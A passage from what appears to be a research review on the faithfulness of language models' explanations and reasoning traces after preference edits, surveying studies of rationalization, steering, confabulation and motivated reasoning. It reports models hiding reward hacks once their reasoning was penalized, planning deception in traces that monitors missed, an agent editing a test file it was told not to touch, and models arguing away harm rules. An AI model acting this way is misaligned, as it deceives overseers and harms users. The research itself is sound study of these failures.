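Low correlations would be expected if models composed a new explanation after the answer was fixed, but they do not prove that models do this. A paragraph of explanation draws on more of the question than a single answer does, so even an honest explanation would show some mismatch. The two methods of measuring influence also disagree by a factor of two or more. When Admoni and colleagues used preference optimization to train models toward the more consistent explanations, the gains carried over to new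 subject areas but not from one method to the other. The size of the mismatch therefore depends heavily on the method. The variation among explanations of one answer is stronger evidence, since all five support the same choice but rely on different parts of the question.

### Why agreement after the choice is cheap

These findings suggest an argument against reading much into an edited model's explanations:

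1. A model can justify any choice attributed to it.
2. When someone asks an edited model to explain a choice it has just made, that choice is in view.
3. The model would therefore give a supporting reason whether or not its values had changed, so support agreement after an edit is weak evidence that they did.

A supporting reason is evidence that a model's values changed only to the extent that the model would give such a reason more often if its values had changed than if only its choices had. Suppose it would do so 95% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second (both figures are invented). A supporting reason is then only 1.12 times as likely if the values changed, so an observer who started at even odds should raise the probability that they changed to about 53%. Asking about 90 items instead of one helps less than it seems to, because the same tendency to defend a visible answer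 would affect every response.

Reasons that cite the new value are almost as easy to produce, since a model can generate the statement that $850 is $250 more than $600 without being patient.

The first premise is too strong. Gemma usually disowned a wrong answer about even numbers, and most of Wu's models refused to defend a response they had not chosen. But the argument needs only a weaker premise, that models can justify most choices between options that each have some merit. Choosing between money now and more money later is one example, as are many of the questions researchers use to measure preferences. The refusals in Wu's study also weaken the argument less than they seem to, because those models had a record that contradicted the user, while an edited model that looks back at its record will find its own edited choice.

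An edited model that kept its old preference for immediate money might print "B" and then write that, on reflection, it would rather have the $600. Such an objection would be a useful warning, but its absence is reassuring only if a model with the old preference would have objected. A developer can check this by inserting the edited model's choices into conversations with the pre-edit model, as if they were its own, and asking it to explain them. In the earlier example, 89% of the edited model's reasons supported its changed choices. If 85% of the pre-edit model's reasons support the same choices, the 89% is very weak evidence that the edit changed the model's preference. If only 30% do, the edited model's explanations are much better evidence, although the edit might also have made the model more likely to defend any choice it is shown.

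The argument also implies that a reason contradicting the choice is more informative than one supporting it. With the same invented figures, a model would fail to support its choice 5% of the time if its values had changed and 15% of the time if they had not. A failure is therefore three times as likely if the values stayed the same, while a supporting reason is only slightly more likely if they changed (95% against 85%).

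### Taking the choice out of view

The second premise holds only for explanations that follow the choice in the same conversation. If an experimenter replaces the answer with a placeholder, as Kumaran and colleagues did, or asks for reasons in a separate conversation, agreement is no longer automatic. Some of the models that Atkinson and colleagues questioned in separate conversations chose well but gave inverted reports. Agreement is stronger evidence when models can fail to show it. If a model with changed values gave a reason that supported its choice 80% of the time, and a model with unchanged values did so 20% of the time, one such reason would raise an observer's estimate of the probability that the values had changed from 50% to 80%.

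This removes only part of the problem. If the question in the new conversation still describes $600 today and $850 in ten months, the edited model may first arrive at the $850, as it would when choosing, and then look for something to say in its favor. The reason would still be a rationalization, even though the model couldn't see its earlier choice. A broader question, such as how to weigh money now against money later, gives the model less to fit its answer to, but the answer may then be general advice about saving, with no clear connection to why the model took the $850.

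## When the reasoning before an answer and the answer itself disagree

A reasoning trace can be a rationalization even though the model writes it before the answer, because the answer can already be determined by then, possibly by a preference edit. Writing the reasons first does prevent the model from fitting them to an answer it has already printed, which is the main weakness of explanations given afterwards.

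### Two routes from an edit to a choice

An edit can change a model's choice by changing the reasons it writes before answering. It can also change the choice directly, through the model's internal activity, in which case the model gives the new answer whatever reasons it writes.

An edit can change a model's choice through the reasoning trace or by bypassing it, and both routes can produce the same text. Offered $600 today or $850 in ten months, the edited payment model may write that an extra $250 is worth the wait and then choose the $850. If the edit works through the trace, that sentence helped produce the choice. If the edit bypasses the trace, the model would have chosen the $850 even after writing a paragraph in favor of the $600. When the model does argue for the $600 and then chooses the $850, bypassing is the more likely explanation, since a model that follows its traces should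 rarely do this.

When the trace and the answer agree, an experimenter can separate the two routes by replacing the trace and letting the edited model finish:

| Trace placed before the edited model's answer | Choice if the answer follows the trace | Choice if the answer is already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace, in favor of waiting | $850 | $850 |
| The pre-edit model's trace, in favor of ready cash | $600 | $850 |
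| No trace | $850 | $850 |

Only the pre-edit model's trace distinguishes them. Deleting the trace is a common test, but it reveals little here because bare-choice training taught the model to print the letter of the later payment without any reasoning. Giving the edited model's trace to the pre-edit model is also of limited help. If the pre-edit model then switches to the $850, the trace is persuasive, but a good rationalization would be too.

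The edit may also fail to reach the reasoned answer at all, as when the payment model reasons its way back to the $600.

### Early tests of unedited models

Well before anyone studied this in edited models, researchers had found reasoning traces that misrepresent what drove an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) put irrelevant cues into prompts. In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

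In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the models' written reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. The larger models often gave the same answer anyway, so their answers depended less on the written reasoning than smaller models' answers did.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning traces before answering. The researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the trace mentioned using the hint was often below 20%.

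Not all of these results count against the models. If a trace contains a planted mistake and the model can still find the right answer, it must either ignore the trace or answer wrongly, and most users would prefer that it ignore the trace. This defense is weaker for preferences. A trace that favors ready cash contains no mistake for the payment model to correct, so if the model ignores it, something other than the trace must determine the choice.

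### Reading the answer before the trace begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside models for answers that exist before the reasoning, which they call pre-committed answers. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four sets of yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, a conclusion followed from some premises, an action was socially acceptable, or a statement about sports was plausible.

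They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They then separated the questions the model went on to answer "yes" from those it went on to answer "no", and calculated a direction:

w = average activity before a "yes" − average activity before a "no"

For each new question, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the activity at the colon pointed along w. If that activity already contains the eventual answer, questions the model goes on to answer "yes" should score higher than those it answers "no". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

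The AUC was at least 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social judgments, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems. Cox and colleagues attribute the weaker result on logic to models often needing the trace to solve those problems. For example, reasoning raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy on them from 65% to 90%. That cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning did not help the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with logic at all, and that model had the lowest AUC on logic problems. A weak signal before the trace may also mean that the model never reaches a firm answer.

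A strong signal does not prove that the model's answer is already fixed. On anachronisms, the largest Qwen model's activity at the colon predicted its reasoned answers almost perfectly, with an AUC that rounds to 1.000. Yet the model was right 75% of the time without reasoning and 87% with it, so it would have answered some of those questions differently without reasoning. The prompts for the two conditions were not identical, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the activity may hold the information that will lead to an answer before that answer is fixed.

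Cox and colleagues also replaced the traces, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. When they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they used a subtly altered trace that implied the opposite answer, the models often followed it. On anachronisms, between 52% and 78% of answers changed, although the models had hardly needed a trace to answer these questions. On social judgments, the task closest to a question of values, only 10% to 38% of answers changed.

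A model can therefore form an answer before the trace and still change it because of the trace. If the payment model worked this way, it would favor the $850 from the start, but a strong enough argument for ready cash could still switch it back to the $600. The table above treats the two routes as exclusive, though an experimenter might find that the old trace reverses some choices and not others.

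### Confabulation and non-entailment

Cox and colleagues used steering to test whether the direction w affects the answer. On questions a model had answered correctly, they added a multiple of w to its activations at every token after the prompt, pushing it toward the wrong answer. This flipped many answers. Equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to w flipped fewer, and their flip rate tended to level off around 50%, as one would expect if the model were guessing.

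The steered model still wrote a trace each time, and each trace had to end in a wrong answer. The researchers sorted these traces by two faults. In confabulation, the trace contains a false claim that supports the new answer. One steered model was asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. It wrote that he is a basketball player and answered "yes". In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer does not follow from them. One model was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand. It repeated this, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

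Another model, GPT-5-mini, did the sorting. To check its consistency, the researchers had it classify a random sample of 200 traces twice:

| Fault in the trace | First run | Share | Second run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation only | 47 | 23.5% | 41 | 20.5% |
| Non-entailment only | 40 | 20% | 35 | 17.5% |
| Both false premises and a conclusion that does not follow | 108 | 54% | 122 | 61% |
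| Neither | 5 | 2.5% | 2 | 1% |

The two runs gave the same label to 81.5% of the traces. The few traces marked as having no fault are probably errors by the judge, since faultless reasoning cannot end in a wrong answer. The sample pools five models and many steering strengths, and traces with both faults became more common as steering grew stronger. The share of traces with each label therefore describes this set of experiments and would change with steering strength.

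In the first run, the answer did not follow from the trace in 148 of 200 cases (74%). Explanations written after a visible choice, by contrast, nearly always support it. Part of the difference probably comes from the models, which were small and heavily steered. But a trace may also reveal an edit more readily than an explanation does, because the model starts writing the trace before there is a printed answer to support.

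Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment, where the final answer doesn't follow from the trace, is evidence that steering bypasses the trace. If steering worked by changing the trace, the trace should have changed to support the new answer, but in these cases it stayed correct. They acknowledge that the steering was still on when the model printed its answer, so it may have pushed the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. Under both explanations, the answer did not come from the written reasons.

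Confabulation is harder to interpret. The researchers see it as a sign that the model picks false premises to suit a conclusion it has already reached. But anyone who believed that Messi played basketball would find it plausible that he took a free throw. Steering may have produced the false belief, which then led to the answer. In that case, steering changed the answer through the reasoning trace. Switching off the steering either during the trace or before the answer would help to decide between these readings, but the researchers leave that for future work.

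Confabulation is also easy to spot in answers to factual questions, but the payment model can defend the $850 without saying anything false. A judge who looks for false premises would find a fault only if the model invented a circumstance, such as a fee on the early payment. Checking for non-entailment works better for choices like this one. "Having cash at hand matters most, so I choose the $850" has the same form as the answer about limes, and a reader doesn't need to know which payment is better to see that the reason doesn't support the choice.

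### Invented support for steered decisions

The models in that study had not been trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues tried the same steering on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on a different kind of decision.

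The models had to decide whether to call a tool, meaning an outside function such as a weather service, or to reply without one. A simple classifier predicted this decision from the model's activity before it had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks. The predictions got worse soon after the reasoning began and were almost perfect by its end. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

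The researchers then steered the models toward or away from tool calls, using 100 new examples for each direction on each benchmark. The strongest steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The unsteered model responded that it could not play music. Under steering, the model's reasoning included the same limitation and speculation about what the user might want, then ended with "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and the model called the tool.

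Two other language models compared each steered response with the original and assigned the change to one of six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 decisions that flipped toward a tool call, across both steered models and the benchmarks. In 108 of these (67%), the steered model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In another 48 (30%), it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. Only 4 of the 88 decisions that flipped away from a tool call involved invented support. In these cases, the models mostly hesitated at length, wavered between the options or argued smoothly for the new decision.

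The difference probably arises because a model has to make something up to justify using a volume control to play a song, whereas it can always find a reason to hesitate. In one case, a steered model had been ready to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, but then treated the missing state as a problem and ended by requesting more details. How often an edited model invents support for its new choice may therefore depend more on how hard that choice is to defend than on how deeply the edit changed the model. Choosing a larger, later payment is easy to defend, so if the payment model rarely invented support, that would not be evidence that it had become patient.

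Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalizes a decision made earlier. One of their results also fits the view that steering works partly by changing the reasoning. In all four comparisons, the strongest steering flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on than with it off. On one benchmark, it flipped 62% of decisions toward a tool call with reasoning and 29% without. Reasoning that only commented on a settled decision should not have made that decision easier to flip. However, the steering acted on every generated token, so a long reasoning trace also gave it more chances to work. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that steering worked largely by changing the trace in at least one other reasoning model.

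Steering can also change the trace without changing the decision. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B still called the tool in 55 of the 100 attempts to steer it away from doing so, but its average reasoning length in those cases grew from 208 tokens to 477. From these traces alone, a researcher might have concluded that steering had made the model much less likely to use tools.

### Traces that matter only in part

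A single trace can contain some reasons that affect the answer and others that do not. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this one step at a time in unedited models, mostly on mathematics problems. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the two effects:

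score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The second measurement detects steps that matter but repeat something the model has already worked out. Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 92% to 90% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50% to 30% when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.20, and the score is their average, 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

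On a standard set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Decorative steps were mixed in with steps that mattered, and in some of the decorative ones the model appeared to check its own work. Another of the models, Nemotron3-Super-120B, kept most of its accuracy when the lower-scoring half of its steps was removed.

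If the same holds for preferences, an old value in an edited model's trace may have no effect on its choice. The payment model might write, "Cash at hand is useful, but the extra $250 is worth a ten-month wait." The remark about cash may be left over from how the model used to discuss money, while the remark about the $250 determines the choice. Counting every mention of ready cash as a lagging reason would then exaggerate how much of the old preference survives. The method does not transfer directly, because it requires altering numbers and few reasons for a preference contain any. An experimenter could instead reverse one remark at a time, for example to "Cash at hand is of no use to me", and see whether the choice changes.

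### Edits made with reasoning off

Developers often train a model to answer directly and then let people use it with reasoning switched on. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful behavior, such as bad medical advice, with reasoning turned off, then turned it back on for testing. The training examples contained no reasoning traces, but they were written answers rather than single letters, so this was not bare-choice training.

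When the models could again write a reasoning trace before answering, they still gave harmful or deceptive answers on subjects well outside those they had trained on. In some traces they openly planned to deceive the user, while in others they presented the harmful answer as sensible, for instance by arguing that a dangerous dose of sleeping pills was safe. Models assigned to monitor the traces often missed the problem when the reasoning sounded benign.

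The open plans show that an edit can change the reasons a model writes even when the training data contains no reasoning. In the payment example, the model would argue for patience in its trace after training on answer letters alone. The benign arguments are closer to confabulation, because they misstate the facts in a way that makes the new behavior look acceptable. Neither kind of trace shows whether the edit changed the answer by changing the reasoning. A model could have followed its plan to deceive, or it could have written the plan when its answer was already fixed.

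Training on answer letters alone may make it easier for the reasoning trace to differ from the trained answer, because it changes a single token that the model may never need to connect with anything it would write in a paragraph. The best evidence so far on this kind of edit comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who trained a model with reasoning off and found that its reports matched its choices comparatively well with reasoning on. They compared weights for five attributes but did not examine the content of the traces. Testing whether the choices depended on the traces would require collecting both from the same edited model, then swapping in traces from the model before the edit.

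### Training that reshapes the reasoning

Ordinary training can also change how a trace relates to its answer. In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot tracked this across four published versions of the open model OLMo-3, each saved after a different stage of training. The first had only been trained to predict text. The other three were saved after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each version answered 100 multiple-choice questions, 20 times per question, with a wrong answer planted in a block of data attached to the question.

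The earliest version gave the planted answer about one time in ten. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled that rate but also made the model more open about the planted answer's influence. It concealed that influence in 43% of the cases where it gave the planted answer, the lowest figure of the four stages. In about half of the responses, the model worked out the right answer, pointed out that the attached data disagreed, and reluctantly gave the planted answer, so the trace explained why the answer departed from the reasoning.

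After preference optimization, the model followed the planted answer slightly less often but concealed that answer's influence more than half the time. It no longer expressed doubt openly, and instead changed constants, dropped minus signs or redefined the terms of the question until its working arrived at the planted answer. Dhoot estimates that it altered the arithmetic 42% of the time and reinterpreted the question 63% of the time, sometimes doing both. These percentages come from another model's reading of the transcripts, backed by manual checks.

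A score for support agreement would rise between these two stages, because the fine-tuned model often printed the wrong answer after reasoning that supported the right one, while the later model's reasoning supported the answer it printed. Yet the earlier traces were more informative, since they included the cause of the answer. If an edited model's reasons and choices came into agreement during further training, a developer could not assume that the reasons had become more accurate.

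The reshaped trace may also influence the answer. After supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, the model did better against the planted answers when it reasoned first than when it had to answer at once. After preference optimization, reasoning gave it no such benefit. Dhoot takes this as a sign that the model was using its reasoning to justify the planted answer, although the measured difference at that stage was too small to distinguish from zero. The study covers one family of models and one type of hint. Each stage also used different data as well as a different algorithm, so the study cannot show that preference optimization itself was responsible.

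Training directly on a model's trace can also make the trace stop matching the model's behavior. A developer who finds remarks about ready cash in the payment model's traces might want to train the model not to write them. Google estimated the effect of such training by analyzing a small existing run that was not part of any production model. The analysis covered reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

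Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased by the same 26% as those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. By this rough estimate, most of the increase in unmentioned hacks came with the increase in total hacks, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning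 hacks at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the decline.

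## New choices defended with old principles

An edited model may still state a principle that its new choices violate, or a prompt may tell it to follow one. Suppose the prompt tells the edited payment model to recommend whatever puts money in the user's hands soonest, but the model recommends $850 in ten months over $600 today. If it writes, "The rule favors the $600, but I recommend the $850," the contradiction is obvious. It could instead write, "The rule is about having money in hand, and the $850 puts more money in the user's hands." This reason has support agreement, but only because the model misstates the principle by leaving out "soonest".

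Unedited models that break a rule often do so openly. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) covers 6,743 trials in which an AI agent broke a regulation, for example by recommending a vendor without the right certification. In 96% of them, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, either presenting its recommendation as an override or naming the rule and then recommending against it. Readers of these replies can see that there is a conflict. When a model instead reinterprets a principle to support its choice, readers have to compare its version of the principle with the written one to find the conflict.

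### Trained one way and instructed the other

Howe and Carroll produced bent principles by giving a model instructions that conflicted with its training. Some of their questions offered a choice between immediate and delayed rewards, and others between a guaranteed middling result and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct to recommend each of the four options (now, later, risky and safe), using about 230 questions per copy. Within ten rounds, the copies usually reached the maximum score for recommending the rewarded option.

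The training prompts contained no principles about time or risk. For the test, the researchers added a "constitution", a short list of principles favoring the opposite of what each copy was trained to choose, and posed about 60 new questions. For example, the copy trained to take gambles was told to put security ahead of potential gains. The researchers ran this test after every round of training, and compliance with the principles fell as training continued. For the copy trained to be safe and told to take risks, compliance was almost 60% after the first round and lower after the second.

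In one test question, the user is on a retreat and must choose between two paths. Path A may lead to hidden treasures or to nothing, while Path B will lead to several useful tools. Under the constitution, the safety-trained copy was supposed to choose the highest potential reward regardless of risk. It chose Path B and wrote that the principle supports this because the highest potential reward is "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". It also wrote that it satisfied the principle of accepting risk because it was willing to risk finding nothing on Path A, which it had rejected.

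The copy trained to take gambles chose Path A under the opposite constitution, but it was more open about the conflict. It acknowledged that one principle required it to prioritize certainty, then wrote that "the potential reward is worth the risk". This is closer to overriding the principle than to reinterpreting it, although the copy also cited a general principle of helpfulness in support in the same trace.

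The test prompt encouraged this kind of reasoning. It first asked the model which option it wanted, then told it to explain how each principle "supports your choice" and how the choice fulfilled any principle that seemed to conflict with it. A model whose choice did conflict with a principle had to bend the principle or disobey part of the prompt. Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt that left out the first question and told the model to apply the principles to both options. Compliance was higher, but in most settings it still fell during training. The conflict between training and instructions therefore matters under either prompt, but the first prompt probably exaggerates how often a model would bend a principle unprompted.

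### Rating the reasoning from 1 to 5

To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll gave another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the principles, the question and the trained model's reasoning, and had it rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (not at all genuine, or fully motivated). The instructions listed telling the truth, being logical and using the constitution as signs of genuine reasoning, and lying, jumps in logic and ignoring the constitution as signs of motivated reasoning. Over the ten rounds, the average rating went from mostly genuine to highly motivated.

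The scale does not clearly separate distorting a principle from overriding it. A model that wrote "The principle favors the gamble, but I prefer certainty" would be honest but would also set the constitution aside, and the instructions do not specify which matters more. Any answer that violates the constitution gives the judge some reason for a high rating, so part of the rise in ratings may just reflect the fall in compliance.

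### Reasonable readings of a vague principle

A judge may also mistake a reasonable reinterpretation for a motivated one. In another of Howe and Carroll's examples, the choice is between a fine katana now and a legendary sword in a year, and the constitution favors "the greatest long-term benefits". The model, trained to prefer immediate rewards, chose the katana because the sword might disappoint and might no longer be needed by then. Howe and Carroll count this as motivated reasoning, but a judge they asked to check the choice found the argument persuasive. Someone who had seen many promises broken could sincerely read the principle the same way.

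The judge sometimes flagged motivated reasoning where there was none. For the safety-trained copy, almost 60% of the answers after the first round followed the constitution, but the judge rated only 45% of the responses as mostly genuine or better. So about 15% of all responses, or a quarter of those that complied, must have followed the constitution but received a worse rating. Howe and Carroll treat many of these as false positives. With an earlier version of their judging prompt, the judge missed 20% of the motivated reasoning.

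This objection is stronger against individual ratings than against the trend. The principles were equally vague in every round, so vagueness alone cannot explain why the model's interpretation of them changed. Some of the interpretations are also hard to defend, such as taking "highest potential reward", with an instruction to disregard risk, to mean a guaranteed, medium-sized reward.

To test a doubtful reading, an experimenter could ask the safety-trained copy in a separate conversation which path has the highest potential reward, without asking it to choose one, so that nothing depends on the answer. If it names Path A, it understands the phrase in the ordinary way and departed from that meaning only to defend Path B. If it names Path B, training may have changed how it understands the phrase, and its use of the principle could be sincere.

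Another way is to remove the vagueness, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) did with unedited coding agents whose tests contradicted their written specification. Some agents cheated by redefining which instruction counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, edited a test file it had been told not to modify, on the grounds that the ban might be meant "for the normal case". The five models that cheated did so in 88% of the relevant episodes. After the researchers added one sentence specifying which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, so the agents had apparently been using a real ambiguity.

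Howe and Carroll ran nearly the same test with a stricter prompt. They told the model to recommend the highest potential payoff "even if it involves greater risk", which leaves little to interpret, and gave similar instructions for the other three options. Since compliance still fell in most settings, vague instructions are unlikely to be the main cause.

### Principles from the prompt and the model's own

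The bent principles in Howe and Carroll's experiments came from the prompt, so they are not lagging reasons, which reflect values the model had before the edit. The model would probably have mentioned these principles whatever its values had been, particularly since it was prompted to work through them one by one. Their appearance in the trace is therefore no evidence that an old preference survived.

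The experiment's design supports this distinction. The researchers trained two copies of the same model in opposite directions and gave them opposite constitutions. The original Llama cannot have preferred both gambles and guaranteed results on the same questions, so at least one copy bent a principle that was not a preference training had replaced.

A statement can be both a lagging reason and a bent principle, as in the payment example: "What matters most is having cash at hand, and $850 leaves more of it at hand." If the prompt had included an instruction to prioritize ready cash, the same sentence would be weak evidence of the model's former values.

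A test with the model's own earlier principles would have to keep them out of the prompt. Before the edit, researchers would ask the model for its principles in several separate conversations and keep the ones it stated consistently. They would need to check that it followed them, because unedited models often don't. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 stated it would unconditionally refuse requests for help with burglary, then advised a user who wanted to "snag a piece of my neighbor's yard". The model may not have classified this as burglary, so researchers would also have to ask it before the edit which option each principle favors on every test item, and record its answers.

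They would then train the model toward choices that violate one of the principles, without mentioning that principle in the training data, and ask the model for its reasons. In a separate conversation, they would ask whether the edited model still holds the principle. If it doesn't, its new choices don't conflict with its principles. If it still professes the principle but now says that the principle favors the other option, they could tell from the earlier record that its interpretation has changed. They would also train a control model toward choices that the principle already favored, to see how much such interpretations change after any training.

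### Rules trained in before the conflict

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the closest experiment to this test so far in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b to adopt five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and preferring six listed cheeses. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as math problems. The rules were not in the prompt, so any mention of them came from the earlier training.

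Before the conflicting training, the models with the added rules answered at most 1.4% of the rewritten requests harmfully, compared with 8% for the original gpt-oss-20b. Halfway through, the rates were 60% and 82%, and by the end they were about equal. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the added rules argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply. One called a shiv, an improvised knife, "just a small weapon", and another wrote that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because it was a "non-lethal crime". After the same reinforcement learning, the original model argued this way in only 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem.

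The edited models had therefore kept the rule but narrowed it. Putting the full list of rules back into the prompt did not bring harmful answers close to their earlier level. But the gap between 92% and 34% may partly reflect a habit of discussing rules. Khursheed and colleagues had trained the models on reasoning that consulted the rules before answering, and a model with this habit has to discuss a rule before breaking it. The original model rarely brought up the rules, so it had less need to argue against them.

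Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training for reward can favor motivated reasoning even when the reward does not evaluate the reasoning. This fits the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, in which the grader saw only the final answer. If the model had concluded in its trace that "the harm rule applies", it would usually have refused and received a low score. When it argued against applying the rule, its answers scored well, so training made such arguments more likely.

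The same explanation does not fully cover Howe and Carroll's results, because their training prompts contained no opposing principles to argue away. Their models reinterpreted principles that first appeared in the test to fit their choices. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) reports a similar result with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that was trained to favor gambles and sometimes rationalized its choices. Other models trained on its written reasoning and answers also learned to rationalize breaking a rule, and could do so even when no answer in the training data broke one. A strong enough preference may lead a model to reinterpret whatever principle it is given, though the models trained on Qwen's output could also have copied its style of argument.

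The experiment by Khursheed and colleagues concerned harmful requests, and it is unclear whether choices between harmless options would work the same way. Their cheese rule offers a simple way to test this. After the first stage of training, the models almost always chose a listed cheese, which the original model rarely did. The later reinforcement learning did not reward breaking this rule. Researchers could apply bare-choice training toward unlisted cheeses and see whether the model drops the rule, cites it despite breaking it, or reinterprets it to cover Époisses.

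### Probing for motivated reasoning

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal activity, so its prediction does not depend on how convincing the written reasoning is. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect motivated reasoning in three unedited models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model or a tag marking one option as correct. They labeled a response "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, "aligned" if it chose that option either way, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer despite the hint.

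Probes that read the activity just before the trace began separated motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint. That range is well above chance, but the probes would still make many errors. These early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete trace, on the narrower task of separating motivated responses from aligned ones. Probes applied at the end of the trace outperformed GPT-5-nano by a wide margin for the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama. For the expert and tag hints, the researchers had removed traces that mentioned the hint, so GPT-5-nano had no open admission to find.

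Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favored. At the end of the trace, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even though the trace did not mention the hint. In one set of tests on Qwen, accuracy at a middle layer was 99% at the start of the trace, fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

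Their label is broader than motivated reasoning as defined here. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that changes its answer because of one may be reasoning well. If it then leaves the expert out of its trace, the trace is unfaithful, but the model may not have slanted its arguments to fit the answer. The researchers also do not know which features the probes use. A probe could do fairly well by detecting that the model is unsure of its answer, since hints sway an unsure model more easily.

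Applying the method to bent principles would be harder. If researchers trained a probe to distinguish the edited payment model's activity when the prompt's principle favors its trained choice from its activity when the principle opposes it, the probe might only detect which principle is in the prompt, much as the hint probes detected the hint. To avoid this, researchers would need to use only prompts where the principle opposes the choice, and train the probe to separate responses that bend the principle from those that openly override it. A person would have to label those responses first, so the probe would learn any mistakes in the labels.

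### Stronger preferences and one-sided reasoning

How one-sided a trace is may depend on how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. People show confirmation bias, a tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for it in three unedited models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers without any reasoning as its prior belief, and measured the strength of that belief with normalized entropy:

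entropy = −(1 / log n) × sum of p × log p over the n answers

The entropy is 1 when all answers are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. If the payment model gives each of the two payments a 50% probability, the entropy is 1. At 95% and 5%, it is about 0.29, which counts as a stronger belief.

Wan and colleagues studied Mistral-7B most closely. When it had a stronger belief about a commonsense question, it tended to write a shorter trace, with more about the answer the trace supported and less about why the others were wrong. The trace was also more likely to support the model's initial answer. The researchers then had models read traces, written by another model, that supported an answer the reader had not initially favored. The table shows how often the reader switched to that answer.

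| Questions | Trace written by | Trace read by | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| Commonsense | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
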